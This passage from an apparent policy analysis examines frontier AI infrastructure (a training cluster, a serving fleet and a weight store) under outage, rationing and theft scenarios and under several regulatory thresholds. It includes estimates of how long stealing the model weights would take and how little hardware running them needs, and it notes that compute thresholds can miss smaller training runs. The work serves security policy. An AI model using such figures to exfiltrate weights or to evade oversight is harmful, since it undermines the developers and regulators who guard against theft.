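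The delay matters more than the lost work. If the site is down for 90 days, the run finishes 90 days late, plus the time needed to repeat the lost work. The idle computing would be worth about $4.3 billion. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. A company of that size could probably survive the loss, though it would hurt.

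The developer could shorten the delay by renting a site half as powerful. Over the 90 days it would do 45 days' worth of work there, then return to its own cluster and finish 45 days late. The rented site would need 500,000 H100-equivalents, about 3% of Epoch's estimated world total at the end of 2025, and they would have to be close together and idle. Rebuilding the cluster from scratch would take much longer. GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026) gives construction times of just over a year to about 3.6 years for sites of this kind.

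Customers would not notice this at first, because the serving fleet would still be running the existing models, but they would get the next model late. The developer would also fall behind its rivals. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months, which implies growth of about a third in 90 days.

### Losing 40% of the serving fleet

Suppose eight of the twenty serving sites fail at once, perhaps because they rent space from the same cloud company. Demand at the busiest hour is 85% of the fleet's full capacity, and the remaining sites can handle 60%. Spare capacity absorbs 15 points of the 40-point loss, and customers go without the other 25, which is 29% of what they wanted.

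Who goes without depends on how the developer rations the rest. The split between customers below is another assumption.

| Customers | Demand at the busiest hour | Served if everyone takes the same cut | Served if critical operators and businesses come first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals, utilities, emergency services and banks | 10 | 7.1 | 10 |
| Other businesses | 45 | 31.8 | 45 |
| Individuals who pay | 15 | 10.6 | 5 |
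| Individuals who use the free service | 15 | 10.6 | 0 |
| Total, rounded | 85 | 60 | 60 |

With equal cuts, nearly three in ten of a hospital's requests would fail. Its software could retry them, but if every customer's software did so, the same 25 points of work would still go undone and the queue would grow. With a priority list, the hospital would notice no difference, provided the developer knew which accounts belonged to hospitals.

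The shortage would also end whenever demand fell below 60 points, as it might at night, and customers could postpone some work until then.

Fifteen percentage points of spare capacity may be an overestimate. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* summarizes a May 2026 finding that demand for tokens, the chunks of text that models process, seems to be growing much faster than supply. A fleet with no spare capacity at the busiest hour would leave 40% of demand unmet, and rival services would probably be just as full.

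However, the calculation leaves out the training cluster, which could be a large reserve for the serving fleet. The 25-point shortfall comes to 150 MW, or 15% of the training cluster's capacity. If the cluster's chips and software were ready to serve customers, the developer could cover the whole shortfall by slowing its training run. Using the serving fleet to back up the training cluster would be harder, since training works best with chips close together and the serving sites are scattered. Under a rule as strict as FEMA's for dams, officials would count the reserve only if the developer had tested it.

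None of this spare capacity would help against a faulty model, since all twenty sites would be running it.

### Copying the weight store

Stealing a copy of the weights does not reduce service. On the same 100-point scale, the fleet can handle 100 both before and after the theft, and the training run loses no time.

Destroying the store would also do little harm. Each of the twenty serving sites needs its own copy of the weights to run the model, so the developer could recover them from any site. But an unreleased model with no copy elsewhere would be lost.

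The stolen copy is also easy to carry and needs fairly little hardware to run. Twenty terabytes fit on one large hard drive. If the developer limited outgoing traffic to ten megabits per second, sending the file out would take 185 days, or about 46 if the thief compressed each weight to four bits. According to the comment on *My picture of the present in AI*, a rack of Nvidia's recent chips has 14 to 20 terabytes of fast memory, so two racks could hold the model. Two racks would serve only a small fraction of the developer's customers, but they could be enough for a team of hackers.

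### The six rules

The table below applies six rules to each object. For the grid rule, it uses the 50 MW threshold in NERC's August 2026 drafts. For the British rule, it assumes that the facilities are in Britain and that Parliament passes the bill's thresholds as introduced.

| Rule | Training cluster | Serving fleet | Weight store |
|---|---|---|---|
| US statutory test: debilitating national harm from loss | Probably not | Possibly, if the whole fleet fails for weeks; no single site | No |
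| Dam-style class: high if an escape would probably kill someone | High if it holds a dangerous model | High if it runs a dangerous model | High if it holds a dangerous model |
| Grid-style threshold: 50 MW per site | Covered, at 1,200 MW | Not covered, at 36 MW per site | Not covered |
| British size threshold: 1 MW, or 10 MW for in-house sites | Covered | Every site covered | Not covered on its own |
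| Dependence of users | Not covered | Covered if critical operators lack substitutes | Not covered |
| Chemical-style theft risk | Covered | Every site covered | Covered |

The training cluster's result under the statutory test is open to dispute. An official could argue that delaying a leading developer by 90 days would harm national security if a rival country caught up in the meantime. This argument would be more convincing if the government had only one developer to rely on, or were counting on the next model for defense. For most purposes, a country with several frontier developers could wait out the delay.

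For the serving fleet, whether an outage would be debilitating depends on its size and length. Losing eight sites would not be debilitating if the critical operators kept their ten points. Losing all twenty for weeks might be, but only if hospitals and utilities had come to rely on the model and could not switch.

The dam-style class is the same for all three objects, because it depends on what could escape and they may all hold the same weights. The class could also fall over time under the incremental harm rule, the reverse of a dam's hazard creep. Stealing a model adds little harm once anyone can download an equally capable one.

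### Why size thresholds miss the weights

The training cluster uses 50,000 times as much power as the weight store, yet a thief could get the same model from either. Both size thresholds cover the cluster but not the store. Lowering them would not solve the problem, because a 20-kilowatt threshold would also cover many ordinary server rooms that hold nothing dangerous.

In Britain, the data center rules would apply to the weight store if the developer kept it at the training site, but not if the developer moved it to a separate, closely guarded building. The move might well improve security, since fewer people could get near the weights, but the regulator would no longer oversee the store.

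Size thresholds also cover sites with no frontier models. Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) reports more than 350 publicly announced campuses of over 100 MW since early 2021. A government that designated all of them to protect frontier AI would spend much of its effort on sites that have no frontier models. NERC's threshold, by contrast, is meant to protect the grid.

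The fleet's result under the grid rule depends on a guess that each site uses 36 MW. If each used 60 MW, all twenty would be covered, although customers would be no more dependent on them. More efficient chips could take a covered site below the threshold while it served the same hospitals. A rule based on users' dependence would give the same result before and after either change.

A training cluster, a serving fleet and a weight store would all belong to the broad AI sector that ARI proposes, but officials would still have to decide what to require for each.

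### Training compute as a trigger

Laws such as California's SB 53, which sets a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations, do not use building size as a criterion. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes that the total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), so a developer cannot stay below the threshold by moving work to those stages.

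A compute threshold is better suited to addressing the risk of theft than a power threshold because it is tied to the model. Security duties could apply to the model's weights in the training cluster, at the serving sites and in the weight store. The hypothetical cluster would reach 10²⁶ operations in less than three days, and the full 120-day run would use about 4 × 10²⁷.

But Anthropic disclosed on December 4, 2026, that most Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used under 10²⁶ operations. The disclosure came in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, an article by its chief science officer (Kaplan, 2026). *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong post (backslashN, 2026), quotes the article's remark that "in many cases they used considerably less" and reports that Anthropic staff confirmed that the total includes reinforcement learning.

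Most of those models would therefore fall below California's threshold. Anthropic would still be a frontier developer under the law if it had trained at least one larger model, but the security plan the law requires is for frontier models and would not cover the weights of the smaller ones. The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ would cover more of them. Nobody outside the company can say how many, because "considerably less" could mean above or below that threshold.

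The commenter Vladimir_Nesov replied to backslashN that the statement is consistent with Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10²⁶ operations. If they did, the threshold still covers the models most worth stealing. But Nesov also guesses that Fable 5.0 took about 3 × 10²⁶ operations and that newer methods could match it with a third as many, which would put an equally capable model at the threshold. If methods keep improving, a fixed threshold will miss models as capable as those it once covered.

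Anthropic's disclosure also weakens the case for treating the giant cluster as irreplaceable. On the assumptions above, one of the developer's 30 MW serving sites could complete a 10²⁶-operation run in about 96 days. That site makes up only 5% of the fleet, less than the fleet's spare capacity, and is too small to fall under the grid rule. A developer that lost its gigawatt cluster could therefore still train a model on the scale of most Claude models released in 2026, though it would have much less computing for experiments. A government that watched only very large sites could miss such a run, which is why backslashN calls the news bad for international agreements that rely on monitoring computing. Nesov replies that this depends on how much computing the more dangerous abilities require.

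Spending would be a better sign of a large developer. At $2 per chip-hour, a 10²⁶-operation run would cost about $140 million, roughly 1.4% of what Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in one quarter. The FRONTIER Act includes a spending test but also requires more than 10²⁶ operations, so the test does not cover a developer whose models all stay below that number.

California is already reconsidering its approach. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* lists a review of the law's definition of a frontier model, due by January 1, 2027, and annually after that. The recommendations in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) would have the state set baseline standards for all AI companies. That would remove the gap below the threshold, but the state would then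 have to decide what minimum to require of a small company with a harmless model.

Another possible trigger is pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before the later stages of training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November 2026 that developers use it to set common limits on how fast they advance, and Kaplan published Anthropic's figures in reply. Loss would reveal a model that improved with little computing power. But it does not reflect reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at writing code and perhaps at hacking. Tests of the finished model's abilities would be a more direct way to decide which weights to guard, but they come too late to protect the early checkpoints.

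### What each object needs

The serving fleet needs continuity duties that apply to the company rather than to each building. The developer should keep a priority list, test its reserve capacity and practice restoring an earlier model. Regulators could base the strength of these duties on how many critical operators depend on the service and how long they would take to switch. Physical protection is less urgent at any one site, because losing one removes 5 points of capacity and the fleet has 15 to spare. But every site holds a copy of the weights, so the security duties must apply at all twenty.

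The government can mostly leave the training cluster's continuity to its owner, who would bear most of the cost of a long outage. But the cluster should meet the grid's rules on sudden drops in demand, to protect other customers, and if the developer counts it as a reserve for hospitals, the developer should have to prove that the reserve works. The government has a stronger reason to help with physical protection, because the cluster is a single expensive target that could take years to replace. It also has a stronger reason to help prevent theft, because the cluster's checkpoints may contain a model more capable than any the public has seen. Officials would need to know how a site is being used, since a cluster can switch from training to serving. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers publish how they allocate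 their computing, which would help if the figures were broken down by site.

The weight store needs strong security against theft, including guards and locks, because an intruder could leave with the whole model on a drive. It needs almost no continuity duties beyond a backup. The security duty should start with the model, as in the strictest option from Mitch and colleagues, under which a developer registers a model, receives a tier based on its risk and submits a security plan for approval. An inspector who began with a registered model could ask where every copy was and would have 22 places to check before counting the distant backup, whereas a list of large buildings would lead the inspector to the cluster.
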